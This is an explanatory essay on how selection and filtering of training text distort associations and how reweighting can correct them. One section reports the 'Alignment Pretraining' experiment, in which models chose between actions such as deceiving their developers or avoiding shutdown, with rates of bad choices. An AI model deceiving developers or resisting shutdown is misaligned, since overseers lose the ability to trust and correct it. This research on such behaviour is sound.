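The true ratio of divorce rates is then at least the observed ratio divided by the product of the two groups' bias factors. If x and y are 2 in both groups, each B is 4/3, and the true ratio is at least 2 / (4/3 × 4/3), or 1.1, so musicians would still divorce more often than others. If x and y are 3 in both groups, the lower limit falls to 0.62, and selection could explain the whole difference.

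If all four numbers are equal, the lower limit reaches one when they reach the E-value, which is 2.2 here. Selection through fame cannot fully explain the association if all four numbers are below 2.2, but larger numbers do not prove that it does.

An E-value of 2.2 is not very reassuring for web text, because selection there can be extremely strong. If half of the musicians with biographies are famous, compared with one in a thousand of those without, then y is 500 for musicians. Their bias factor is almost 2 even if fame only doubles the divorce rate. If the same figures hold for people who aren't musicians, the lower limit is 0.75.

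Zetterstrom and colleagues get their sharper bounds by applying the bias factor only to the people who were not selected, since the rates among those selected are known. Suppose again that x and y are both 2, and that half the people in each group have biographies. The divorce rate among all musicians is then at least 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 / (4/3)), or 35%. The rate among everyone else is at most 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 4/3), or 23%. The true ratio is at least 1.5, compared with 1.1 under the older method. But if only one person in a thousand has a biography, the new limit is almost the same as the old one.

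Simulations showed the same pattern. With 80% of the population selected, the new bounds for ratios were about a fifth as far from the truth as the old ones, on a logarithmic scale. This advantage almost disappeared when the researchers treated the selected share as unknown. For differences between percentages, the old bounds were on average more than 100 points from the truth, which makes them useless, while the new ones were within about 8 points even without the selected share. These results assume that the researcher knows the true values of x and y, which nobody does for unwritten text.

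The method also requires a variable, such as fame, that fully accounts for the link between the outcome and selection. If diners post reviews because the meal was superb, the outcome directly affects selection, so no such variable is available. Mitchell, Hartley and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias*, add that choosing the strengths can be subjective and that the method gives no single best estimate. When many variables affect selection, as on the web, the bounds can be too wide to be informative.

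### Searching over possible pass rates

A researcher can also try many sets of pass rates and see which would produce the observed association. Griffith and colleagues did this for an early report that smokers seemed to be protected from COVID-19. Smokers made up 27% of the general population but only 5% of the sample. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection, varied how infection affected selection, and allowed modest interactions between smoking and infection in their effects on selection. In 40% of the settings they tried, selection alone made smoking appear to double or halve the odds of infection.

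This shows that ordinary-looking selection can produce a large false association. The researchers chose which settings to include, so the result does not mean that the report had a 40% chance of being wrong. They also set the effect of smoking on selection at 22 percentage points, the gap between 27% and 5%. But those two shares determine only the ratio of the selection probabilities, not the difference between them. Smokers were about one seventh as likely as non-smokers to enter the sample.

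The result of a search also depends on the choice of model. Griffith and colleagues added the effects of smoking and infection, so selection could distort the association even without an interaction. If they had multiplied the effects, the cross ratio would have equalled the interaction term, and a search without interactions would have found no distortion. A search therefore provides little evidence unless the researcher has some reason to expect pass rates in the chosen range.

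Such a search is more informative when pass rates are high. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* tried a grid of selection strengths for the survey in which 88% of people agreed to have their records linked. Selection could have created the negative association between smoking and the rectal examination only if smoking and having had the examination each cut the odds of consent by about 70%, which the paper describes as unlikely. Large differences in pass rates are much harder to rule out when only a tiny share of events leaves any trace on the web.

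### Probing a model with unrelated pairs

If the corpus is secret, an auditor can still test the model. Epidemiologists look for selection by checking pairs of variables that should be unrelated, called negative controls. For example, genes do not determine a person's age, so a strong link between a genetic variant and age in a group of patients suggests a problem with the sample. Mitchell and colleagues found such a link on chromosome 5 among 11,085 UK Biobank participants who had had heart attacks. The link was absent from the full cohort, as expected if selecting heart-attack patients had created it. They found no such link when they tested sex instead of age.

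To test a language model, an auditor picks two properties that are unrelated in the target population but probably both affected which text entered the corpus. The auditor writes prompts in many wordings that state one property and leave the other open, as McMilin's pronoun test does with dates and gender. The auditor then changes the stated property and measures how much the model's probabilities for the other change. It helps to include a comparison that selection should not affect, such as weekday of birth and gender. If changing the weekday shifts the pronoun probabilities as much as changing the year does, the test is probably measuring something other than selection.

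As with McMilin's results, a positive result shows that the model has the association but not where it came from. A negative result is also ambiguous. The sample may be too small to detect a link, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid gendered words without removing what it learned from the corpus. Suitable pairs are also scarce, since even gender and age are related among living people because women live longer on average.

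Testing unrelated pairs also cannot reveal a real association that selection has hidden. To find one, the auditor has to take pairs whose association in the population is known and check whether the model's association is too weak or has the wrong sign.

### Retraining on differently selected text

Researchers can test whether selection causes a model's association by training the same model on differently selected text. Frauen and colleagues describe the choice of training text as a treatment and the model's performance as the outcome. Most such experiments have measured performance, but researchers could measure an association in the same models.

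An early large example is Longpre, Yauney and colleagues' *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on text that differed in its age, sources and filters. Removing low-quality pages improved results on most tasks but also made the models produce more toxic text. Removing toxic pages had the opposite effects. One possible reason that quality filtering increased toxicity is that some high-quality training text was also toxic. Books, for example, scored high on both measures. Longpre and colleagues measured how the two scores were related in the corpora. In the models, they measured task results and toxicity but did not measure whether filtering had changed an association between two properties.

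*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri and colleagues, examines whether filtering is necessary. The researchers took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions, using filters that ranged from single rules to the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. They trained models of several sizes on each version for different lengths of time. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the raw text if they trained for long enough.

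Raw text needed more training to overtake filtered text when the collection was larger. With a billion-parameter model, it overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes through 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full 240-trillion-token crawl, raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

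If developers can eventually stop filtering, filtering will no longer create associations, though the effects of writing, publishing and crawling will remain. The experiment does not show how much difference this would make. It mainly measured how well models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written documents. The first two are filtered web corpora, and the researchers did not test any association between properties.

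In a more relevant experiment, they added web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original pool. Larger models mostly benefited from this, probably because they could recognize a shuffled page and treat it differently. But when the shuffled text was twice the size of the pool, the advantage disappeared for the first token of a page, where the model has no earlier words from which to tell whether the page is shuffled. Similarly, the mixture of texts in a corpus should matter most when a prompt gives no clue about which kind of text applies, as in McMilin's unspecified tasks.

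Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for text they expected to do harm by teaching wrong answers, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". For questions from four subjects of a knowledge benchmark, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. This is reassuring about false statements, but a selection of only true statements can still distort an association. For example, every sentence in a set of biographies may be correct even if four times as many of them are about men as about women.

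### Varying how a corpus portrays a subject

The experiment that comes closest to measuring an association concerns how text portrays AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on mostly the same 550 billion tokens. They removed most text about AI for one model. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of situations, where the bad choice might be to deceive its developers or avoid being shut down.

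The added documents described situations like those in one set of questions but not in the other. The table gives the percentage of bad choices:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Each figure is an average over eight prompt formats with different wording and answer order. The results are good evidence that changing how a corpus portrays a subject can change what a model associates with that subject. Only the good examples had an effect in situations that the added documents did not cover.

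The effects also changed with later training. After all four models received the same further training, the one with added good behaviour still made far fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one. But the model with added bad behaviour now also made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one. An association in the pretraining corpus may therefore affect the finished model differently from the model just after pretraining.

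Tice and colleagues changed the corpus much more directly than ordinary selection does. Each question in the first set had, on average, almost 2,800 documents written to match it for each kind of behaviour. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including neutral and favourable text about AI, so it changed both the amount of text about AI and how that text portrayed AI. Giving the models the same choices with a human character would help show whether the documents changed the link between AI and bad behaviour, or the models' predictions of how any character would behave.

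*Social Priors* (2026) varied how documents portray the people who use AI, and studied the effect on how models trust and cooperate. The researchers further trained an existing model, Qwen3-32B, on the documents. For comparison, they also trained it on Tice and colleagues' two sets of documents. Those sets are almost the same size, but they differ from the documents about users in genre, situations and the models that wrote them. As the paper acknowledges, the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of changing whose behaviour the documents describe.

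A test of selection itself could avoid many of these problems by applying two filters to real pages, with each filter keeping the same number. One filter would keep a random half of the pages. The other would be the earlier filter, which keeps 20% of the pages that are both polished and accurate, or are neither, and 80% of the rest. If the four kinds of page are equally common to begin with, most of the polished pages this filter keeps are inaccurate. Researchers could train several models on each corpus from different random starting points and measure how strongly each model associates polish with accuracy. Neither property would be under-represented in either corpus, so a consistent difference between the two groups of models would have to come from how the second filter combined the properties.

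## When the original relationship can be recovered

Researchers can sometimes recover an association in the original population from a selected sample alone. More often, they also need outside data or the rates at which text passed the selection. They cannot correct for text that had no chance of being selected.

### What selected text reveals by itself

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved a theorem about what selected data can reveal without outside help. Take a causal diagram that includes S, and suppose we want P(Y | X) in the target population. The theorem is:

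selected data determine P(Y | X) if and only if Y ⊥ S | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once we know X, also knowing whether a text survived must not help us predict Y. If this holds, P(Y | X) equals P(Y | X, S = 1), which we can estimate from the corpus.

The earlier filter that dropped every second dialect page passes this test, with the dialect as X and the subject as Y:

selected ← dialect → subject

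A filter that prefers law pages to football pages fails it:

dialect → subject → selected

This is the first of Kenah's two conditions, and it is easy to show that it is sufficient. The harder part of the theorem is showing that it is also necessary. If a diagram fails the test, no method can recover P(Y | X) from the selected data without further assumptions, however many pages there are. The proof constructs two different populations that produce identical samples, like the two towns whose newspapers print the same sentences.

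Further assumptions can help recover the original relationship. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a method by the economist James Heckman, which corrects for selection by assuming straight-line relationships and normally distributed errors. It's hard to see what would justify these assumptions for web pages.

A diagram can also fail when Y has no effect on selection. Suppose a crawler favours sites with big budgets. Those sites pay editors to polish the prose, while careful writers both polish their own prose and check their facts:

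selected ← budget → polish ← care → accuracy

Polish is a collider here because it depends on both the site's wealth and the writer's care. A polished page from a poor site probably had a careful writer, so it is more likely to be accurate than a polished page from a rich site. The crawler mostly fetches pages from rich sites, so polished pages in the crawl are less accurate on average than polished pages on the web as a whole.

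### What outside data add

Data on the target population can rescue some diagrams that fail. Bareinboim and colleagues show that it is enough to find a set of characteristics C for which Y is independent of S given both X and C. The corpus has to record X, Y and C, but the outside source needs only X and C:

P(Y | X) = sum over c of P(Y | X, c, S = 1) × P(c | X)

In the crawler example, C is the site's budget. Suppose 60% of the polished pages from rich sites are accurate, compared with 90% of those from poor sites, and 80% of the polished pages in the crawl come from rich sites. Then 66% of the polished pages in the crawl are accurate. If a survey of the web finds that only 30% of all polished pages come from rich sites, the figure for the whole web is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90%, or 81%. This correction doesn't require checking the accuracy of pages the crawler missed. The same calculation would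 work for the posts about back pain, using ages from a census.

The original relationship can also be recovered using outside data on how common each subject was before filtering. If a filter looks only at subject, the share of dialect pages within each subject stays the same, say 10% for law and 30% for football. Suppose law makes up 20% of the original pages and football the rest, and the filter keeps 90% of law pages and 10% of football pages. In the filtered corpus, 43% of the dialect pages are about law. Someone who knows the original shares of law and football can use Bayes' rule to calculate that the figure was 8% before filtering.

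McMilin applied the theorem to dates and pronouns and found that the condition fails for sentences that don't specify gender. McMilin suggests the US census and labour statistics as sources of data on how unequal men's and women's access to resources was. The formula would also need a measure of that access for the people in the corpus, which web pages rarely give.

### Weighting by the pass rate

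When pass rates are known, the original relationship can also be recovered by inverse probability weighting, which weights each surviving text by one divided by its pass rate. If n pages of some kind reach a filter and each passes with probability r, about nr survive. Weighting each survivor by 1/r brings their total back to about n.

The general version follows from Bayes' rule:

P(X, Y | S = 1) = P(X, Y) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1)

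Only the pass rate P(S = 1 | X, Y) distorts the mix of pages, because P(S = 1) is the same for all of them. Dividing the filtered shares by the pass rate leaves P(X, Y) times a constant, which disappears when we rescale the weighted shares to add up to one.

Here is the calculation for the filter with pass rates of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.85, starting with 1,000 pages of each kind:

| | Neither | Polished only | Accurate only | Both |
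|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages kept | 50 | 450 | 450 | 850 |
| Weight | 20 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.18 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The odds ratio between polish and accuracy goes from 0.21 back to 1, so the two properties are independent again.

In training, a developer can multiply the loss on each page by its weight. In the earlier corpus, 80% of the sentences that begin "In 1850," continue with "he". Giving the sentences with "she" four times the weight would lower the best prediction for "he" to 50%.

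### Weights need the right variables

Weights that depend only on X cannot repair P(Y | X), because all pages with the same X get the same weight and the proportions of Y among them stay the same. If a corpus has lost half of its dialect pages, counting each remaining one twice corrects their under-representation. But if selection has distorted the topics of those pages so that nine in ten are about law, nine in ten will still be about law after weighting.

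*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated heart patients, whose chance of being tested depended on an input X and another factor C. A model trained on the tested patients ranked patients in the wrong order. Weighting the training patients using X alone did not change the ranking. When the weights were based on the true testing probabilities given both X and C, the model ranked a patient with the condition above one without it 64% of the time, even though it still used only X to make predictions.

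The weights must also come from a model that correctly describes how those variables affect selection. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* reports simulations of studies that use genes to investigate the causes of disease. Weights from a correct selection model removed the bias, but weights from a model that left out one cause of selection did not. When the risk factor under study had little effect on selection, these faulty weights produced worse estimates than using no weights.

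Corrections to real data are probably more often partial. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Including only problems that the model solved raised the measured rate of faithful reasoning from 51% to about 58%. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem closed 23% of that gap, and a more flexible estimate of how the number of steps affected success raised this to 34%.

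Finally, every kind of text in the target population must have some chance of selection, a condition called positivity. If a kind of text is never selected, the sample has no examples of it to weight. Griffith and colleagues warn that researchers cannot tell from the observed data alone whether positivity holds or whether the selection model is right.

### What large weights cost

Weighting restores the totals, but it doesn't recover what the missing pages contained. In the table above, 50 pages represent 1,000, so any peculiarity they happen to share is counted twenty times.

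The effective sample size measures this cost. If the values on different pages are independent and all have variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², where Σ means the sum over all pages. A plain average of m pages has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when m is:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, this is 4,000² / 25,621, so the 1,800 surviving pages carry about as much information as 625 equally weighted ones. The 50 most heavily weighted pages account for 78% of the denominator. The corrected odds ratio of 1 has a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.37, the same as in a sample of 625 pages with equal numbers of each kind.

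Researchers often cap large weights to reduce this uncertainty. As *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* explains, capping lowers the variance but adds bias. Capping the weights in the example gives:

| Largest weight allowed | Odds ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.00 | 625 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1,537 |
| 2.22 | 0.11 | 1,650 |
| No weighting | 0.21 | 1,800 |

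A cap of 10 changes the weights of only 50 pages, but it halves the odds ratio. The cap of 2.22 is worse than no weighting, because pages with neither property then get the same weight as pages with one, while pages with both still get less. These weights lower the odds ratio. One common rule lowers every weight above the 95th percentile to that percentile, which is 2.22 in this example.

A developer who wants to correct only the association can use less extreme weights. In the filtered corpus, 72% of pages are polished and 72% are accurate. Weights of 2.78 for pages with neither property, 0.80 for pages with one and 1.10 for pages with both would make the properties independent while keeping both shares at 72%. The effective sample size would be 1,618. Polished pages would remain over-represented, which the developer may well want. The odds ratio would be no more precise than before, though,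 because it would still depend on the same 50 pages.

### Filters and hard cut-offs

A filter is a program, so anyone with the raw crawl can run it and calculate the pass rates. *Olmo 3*, whose pipeline is open, started with 252.6 billion web documents. It used rules to reduce these to 38.8 billion, removed duplicates to leave 9.7 billion, and sorted the remainder into 480 groups by topic and quality. Weighting each group in the final mix by one divided by its average number of copies per page would undo only the last stage, which set how many copies to include. To correct for the earlier stages, someone would also have to label a sample of the raw documents by topic.

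But the developers dropped the bottom 40% of pages on each topic, and weighting the remaining pages can't restore a group that has none left. Removing duplicates caused a similar problem. The pipeline kept only the most recently crawled page from each cluster of nearly identical pages, so older versions had no chance of surviving.

A hard cut-off gives every page a pass rate of either zero or one. Weights based on broader kinds of page can still restore the count of each kind, as long as some pages of that kind survive. Suppose that, of 1,000 pages with neither polish nor accuracy, only 50 scored above the cut-off. A weight of 20 makes those 50 count as 1,000, but the 950 removed pages may have been about different subjects. The weighted data would show the right association between polish and accuracy but might still show the wrong associations with subject. C4's word list removed every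 page that contained a listed word, so no weighting of C4 can show how people use those words.

Weighting methods can give misleading estimates when they ignore cases that could never enter the sample. In simulations reported in *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression*, methods that did so gave estimates about 60% too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 40% of the time.

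Keeping a small random share of the rejected pages preserves positivity, meaning that every page has some chance of being included. Suppose a developer keeps the top tenth of a million pages and a random 1% of the rest. The corpus then has 100,000 pages with a weight of 1 and 9,000 with a weight of 100. When weighted to represent the raw crawl, it has an effective sample size of only about 11,100, but that is enough to measure many associations. The developer could leave the 9,000 pages out of training and use them only for measurement.

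GPT-3's random cut-off gave every page some chance of passing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the cut-off's α as 9, so a page that scored zero still had a 1 in 512 chance. OpenAI said it did this to include some documents unlike the reference text. Anyone with the scores could calculate every page's weight, which is the inverse of its chance of passing, although a weight of 512 would make the correction very noisy.

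Researchers disagree about whether low-scoring pages make a model worse. *QuRating* (2024) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on pages drawn with a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where a higher τ makes the choice more random. With scores for educational value and a τ of 2, average accuracy on ten tasks was 46.7%, the same as with only the top-scoring pages. Perplexity was much better, at 8.9 compared with 10.6. If the scores follow a bell curve and the sample is a small part of the pool, correcting for this selection would only reduce the effective sample size to about 78% of the pages drawn.

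*FIRE* (2025), which combines several quality ratings into one, reports the opposite result, that taking the top-scoring pages worked better than sampling. It attributes this to the combined rating having already selected a varied set of pages. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that including a few rejected pages would do little harm to a large model trained for long enough.

### Correcting for writing and crawling

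Researchers cannot rerun people's decisions about what to write, so they have to get pass rates for the early stages from outside sources. Two medical studies illustrate what this requires.

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, had an unusually good source. The British census asked about many of the same things as UK Biobank, including health, education, housing and cars. The researchers restricted the census records to the ages and areas that UK Biobank had invited, then estimated each volunteer's chance of taking part. Before weighting, some associations had the wrong sign. For example, older volunteers were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health.

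On average, weighting removed 87% of the error in associations between pairs of yes-or-no characteristics. The researchers had used those same characteristics to build the weights, so this figure is too optimistic for associations that the census doesn't cover. When they left out both characteristics in each pair, the weights removed about 69% of the error, which is a better guide. Weighting also made the effective sample much smaller, with the 491,268 volunteers equivalent to between 118,000 and 203,000 people chosen at random, depending on the association.

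*Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* (Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues, 2024) examines COVID-19 patients at a London hospital trust, where Black patients appeared less likely to die than White patients. Other British studies had found a higher risk for Black people. Severe illness and ethnicity both affected who was in hospital, so to correct the comparison, the researchers needed the chance of hospitalisation for each combination of ethnicity and survival.

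National health records gave part of the answer. In the first wave, 0.126% of White adults and 0.238% of Black adults who survived had been in hospital with COVID-19. The published tables did not show how many of the dead had been in hospital, so the researchers assumed 90% for every group. The cross ratio between being Black and dying is then:

(0.90 × 0.00126) / (0.00238 × 0.90) = 0.53

Selection of this kind would roughly halve the odds ratio, enough to make a higher risk look like a lower one. The next table gives hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death with that of White patients, and their 95% intervals. Both columns adjust for age, sex, deprivation and medical history:

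| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Black, first wave | 0.63 (0.39–1.00) | 1.06 (0.56–2.00) |
| Asian, first wave | 1.73 (0.99–3.01) | 2.43 (1.05–5.62) |
| Black, both waves | 0.91 (0.65–1.27) | 1.29 (0.87–1.93) |
| Asian, both waves | 1.94 (1.28–2.93) | 2.06 (1.15–3.67) |

The assumed 90% was too high, as official figures showed that 72% to 82% of COVID-19 deaths in London took place in hospital. This hardly affected the results, because an error shared by all groups cancels in the cross ratio. The results would change if the share differed between groups. For example, if 75% of the Black people who died had been in hospital, compared with 90% of the White people, the cross ratio would be 0.44 and the corrected risk for Black patients would be higher. The researchers found no data on how the share differed between groups, so they tried several guesses, which changed the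 estimates substantially.

The weighted results agree better with other studies, but that is a weak test because some of those studies used the same national records as the weights. The weights also changed the target population from hospital patients to all adults, including those who never caught the virus. A group's higher risk of infection therefore counts towards its risk of death.

A similar repair for web text would need an outside source that covers the target population, uses the same categories as the corpus and shows how selection depends on both properties together. Birth and death registers might do this for the link between gender and birth year in biographies. They would show how many women or men each biography should represent, and weighting the biographies accordingly could restore the right number of women. But the weighted biographies of queens would still contain little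 about the lives of farm labourers. Where no source gives the pass rates, the best available answer is a range, like the bounds that Tudball and colleagues calculate.

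## Reweighting and other remedies in practice

Reweighting can remove an association from a set of texts without removing it from a model trained on them. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* when they tried to weaken thousands of associations at once.

The experiments used labelled pairs of sentences, not a web corpus. In one task, natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In another, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Some words predict the answer by themselves, although no single word should. In SNLI, a dataset for the first task, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples that contain "nobody" are contradictions.

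The researchers looked for weights that would make every label equally common among the examples containing any given word:

(total weight of examples with the word and the label) / (total weight of examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

They wanted this to hold for every word that appeared in at least 100 examples, which meant several thousand words per dataset. Changing one example's weight affects every word in it, so they settled for weights that minimized the sum of the squared errors. In training, they multiplied each example's loss by its weight.

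This table shows how much a label's frequency among examples with a given word, or a given pair of neighbouring words, differs on average from its overall frequency. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them, and QQP contains the Quora questions.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
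| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

In a fourth dataset, MNLI, the gap for single words was already small and the weights made it larger, so the researchers did not pursue that dataset further.

To see whether models still relied on single words, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. They then compared each model's accuracy on two sets of test examples, those where such a word appeared with its usual label and those where it appeared with another. A model that associates "nobody" with contradiction should do better on the first set. The p-value is the probability of an accuracy on the first set at least as high as the one observed if the model's errors fell at random across both sets. For RoBERTa-large, the table gives the largest p-value from three training runs. The LSTMs, an older type of network,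 were each trained once.

| Dataset | Model | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| QQP | RoBERTa | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SNLI | LSTM | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | LSTM | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | LSTM | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

The evidence of bias weakened in every row but the last, and only RoBERTa on QNLI ended up with no clear sign of it. Pretraining cannot explain the bias in the LSTMs, because they learned only from these datasets.

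P-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. A small difference in accuracy gives a tiny p-value if the test set is large enough. So we know some bias remained, but not what share of the original bias the weights removed. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder, or more often mislabelled, in which case even an unbiased model would do worse on them.

### Why the word pairs got worse

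An invented example with two labels shows how balancing a word can unbalance the pairs that contain it. Suppose "nobody" appears in 90 contradictions and 10 other examples. Giving each of the 10 nine times as much weight balances the word. But "nobody" always appears in one of two pairs:

| Pair | Contradictions | Others | Share of contradictions, before | Share of contradictions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
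| "nobody is" | 5 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| "nobody sits" | 85 | 5 | 94% | 65% |

The average distance from 50% rises from 22 percentage points to 28. "Nobody" no longer predicts the label by itself, but only because the two pairs now predict opposite labels and cancel out.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that when models learn the associations of word pairs, they also learn the single-word associations. The researchers measured the size of the gaps but not their direction, so their results leave this uncertain. In the example, "nobody is" is now negatively associated with contradiction, which should weaken the original association. Some of the increase may also be noise, because the researchers drew 200 pairs at random from each dataset and many of these are probably rare. When only a few examples contain a pair, unequal weights make its label shares more erratic.

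A lack of variety could also explain the remaining bias. SNLI has three labels, so balancing "nobody" perfectly would mean giving the 13 exceptions twice the total weight of the 2,368 contradictions. Each exception would then have about 364 times the weight of each contradiction, and the effective sample size would be at most 29. A model can memorise 13 sentences without learning how people generally use "nobody".

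Web pages would probably be harder to balance than these examples. Serrano and colleagues point out that their task was easier because the texts were short, which limited how many words could occur together.

### When weights lose their effect

Weighting training examples may stop mattering once a network fits them all. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 pictures, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the training pictures. Networks trained with different example weights then agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

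The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, but only after more than 100 passes over the training data. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

The weights on training examples matter when a model has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. If it can give the right answer to every training example with near certainty, its loss is close to zero under any weights, so it faces no such trade-off. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

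Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the cause is the loss function and not the size of the network. Write m for the margin, which measures how far the network's scores favour the right answer. Once m is large, the usual loss is roughly e^−m. Multiplying it by a weight w gives:

w × e^−m = e^−(m − log w)

The weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin, a reduction of only 5.5 even for a weight of 256, and it matters less as margins grow during training. Wang and colleagues instead used a loss that falls as 1/m^α. With this loss, a weight of w acts like a division of the margin by w^(1/α), which matters as much for large margins as for small ones. In image tests, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual loss and weights.

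This remedy is hard to apply to language models because the replacement loss, unlike the usual one, is generally not lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

Other remedies stop the network from fitting its training data so closely. Byrd and Lipton restored part of reweighting's effect by penalizing large parameter values, but not by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that a penalty too weak to affect training accuracy much does not help. They also extended the negative result to methods that keep changing the examples' weights during training.

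Stopping training early also helps, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why using a simplified model. Without weights, a network learns to tell common classes apart before rare ones. Weighting the loss makes it learn both at about the same speed, but the end result is the same either way.

Discarding examples of the common class has a more lasting effect than weighting. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing pictures of one animal clearly changed a network's answers, and weighting did not undo the change. A developer with plenty of text could therefore drop some of the over-represented text instead of giving more weight to the rest.

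### Text that a model reads once

Pretraining differs from these experiments because a model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times. It cannot have memorised a page before it is first trained on it, so it still makes errors, and the weights given to different texts influence which errors training reduces most. Some errors would remain even with unlimited training, because texts that begin the same way, for example with "In 1850,", continue differently, so the weights would still change the best prediction.

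Weights do affect pretraining in practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. They doubled the weight on the loss from mathematics without changing the text. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.7% to 38.6%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%.

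Li and colleagues chose the weights to improve ability and did not test whether they remove an association. Their automatic method weights each kind of text in inverse proportion to the square root of the current loss on it. But the results make it unlikely that the effect of weights in pretraining fades away as it did for the pictures of cats and dogs.

Fading of the reweighting effect is more of a concern in fine-tuning. Serrano and colleagues trained RoBERTa for 15 passes, so fading may explain part of the bias that remained. Text repeated in pretraining, such as the best pages in the *Olmo 3* corpus, could have the same problem, because a model can memorise more of a page each time it trains on it.

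Repetition also limits how far a developer can correct a corpus by changing how often each page appears. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text do negligible harm. The filter described earlier kept 50 pages with neither polish nor accuracy, 450 with only polish, 450 with only accuracy and 850 with both. Making the four groups equal required weights of 20, 2.22, 2.22 and 1.18, respectively. To get the same proportions with at most four passes, the developer would train the model on the 50 pages four times, but use only 44% of the pages with one property and 24% of those with both, once each. The model would then process 800 pages, counting repeats, compared with 1,800 if it were trained on every surviving page once.

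### How developers set the mix

Developers already reweight web text, but for other purposes. The method closest in form to inverse probability weighting is DSIR, which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. It aims to make the selected text resemble a chosen target. The program:

1. Counts the words and neighbouring word pairs in each text, sorting them into 10,000 groups.
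2. Estimates how common each group is in the target text and in the raw text.
3. Gives each raw text a weight equal to its estimated probability under the target divided by its estimated probability under the raw text.
4. Draws texts at random, in proportion to their weights.

If the raw text were a selected corpus and the target were a fair sample of everything before selection, the ideal weight for a text x would be:

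P(x) / P(x | S = 1) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

The weight is one divided by the pass rate, times a constant, so in principle the method could correct for selection. But for general-purpose models, the researchers used Wikipedia and books as the target, so their weights shift the corpus towards the people and subjects that encyclopedias and publishers select.

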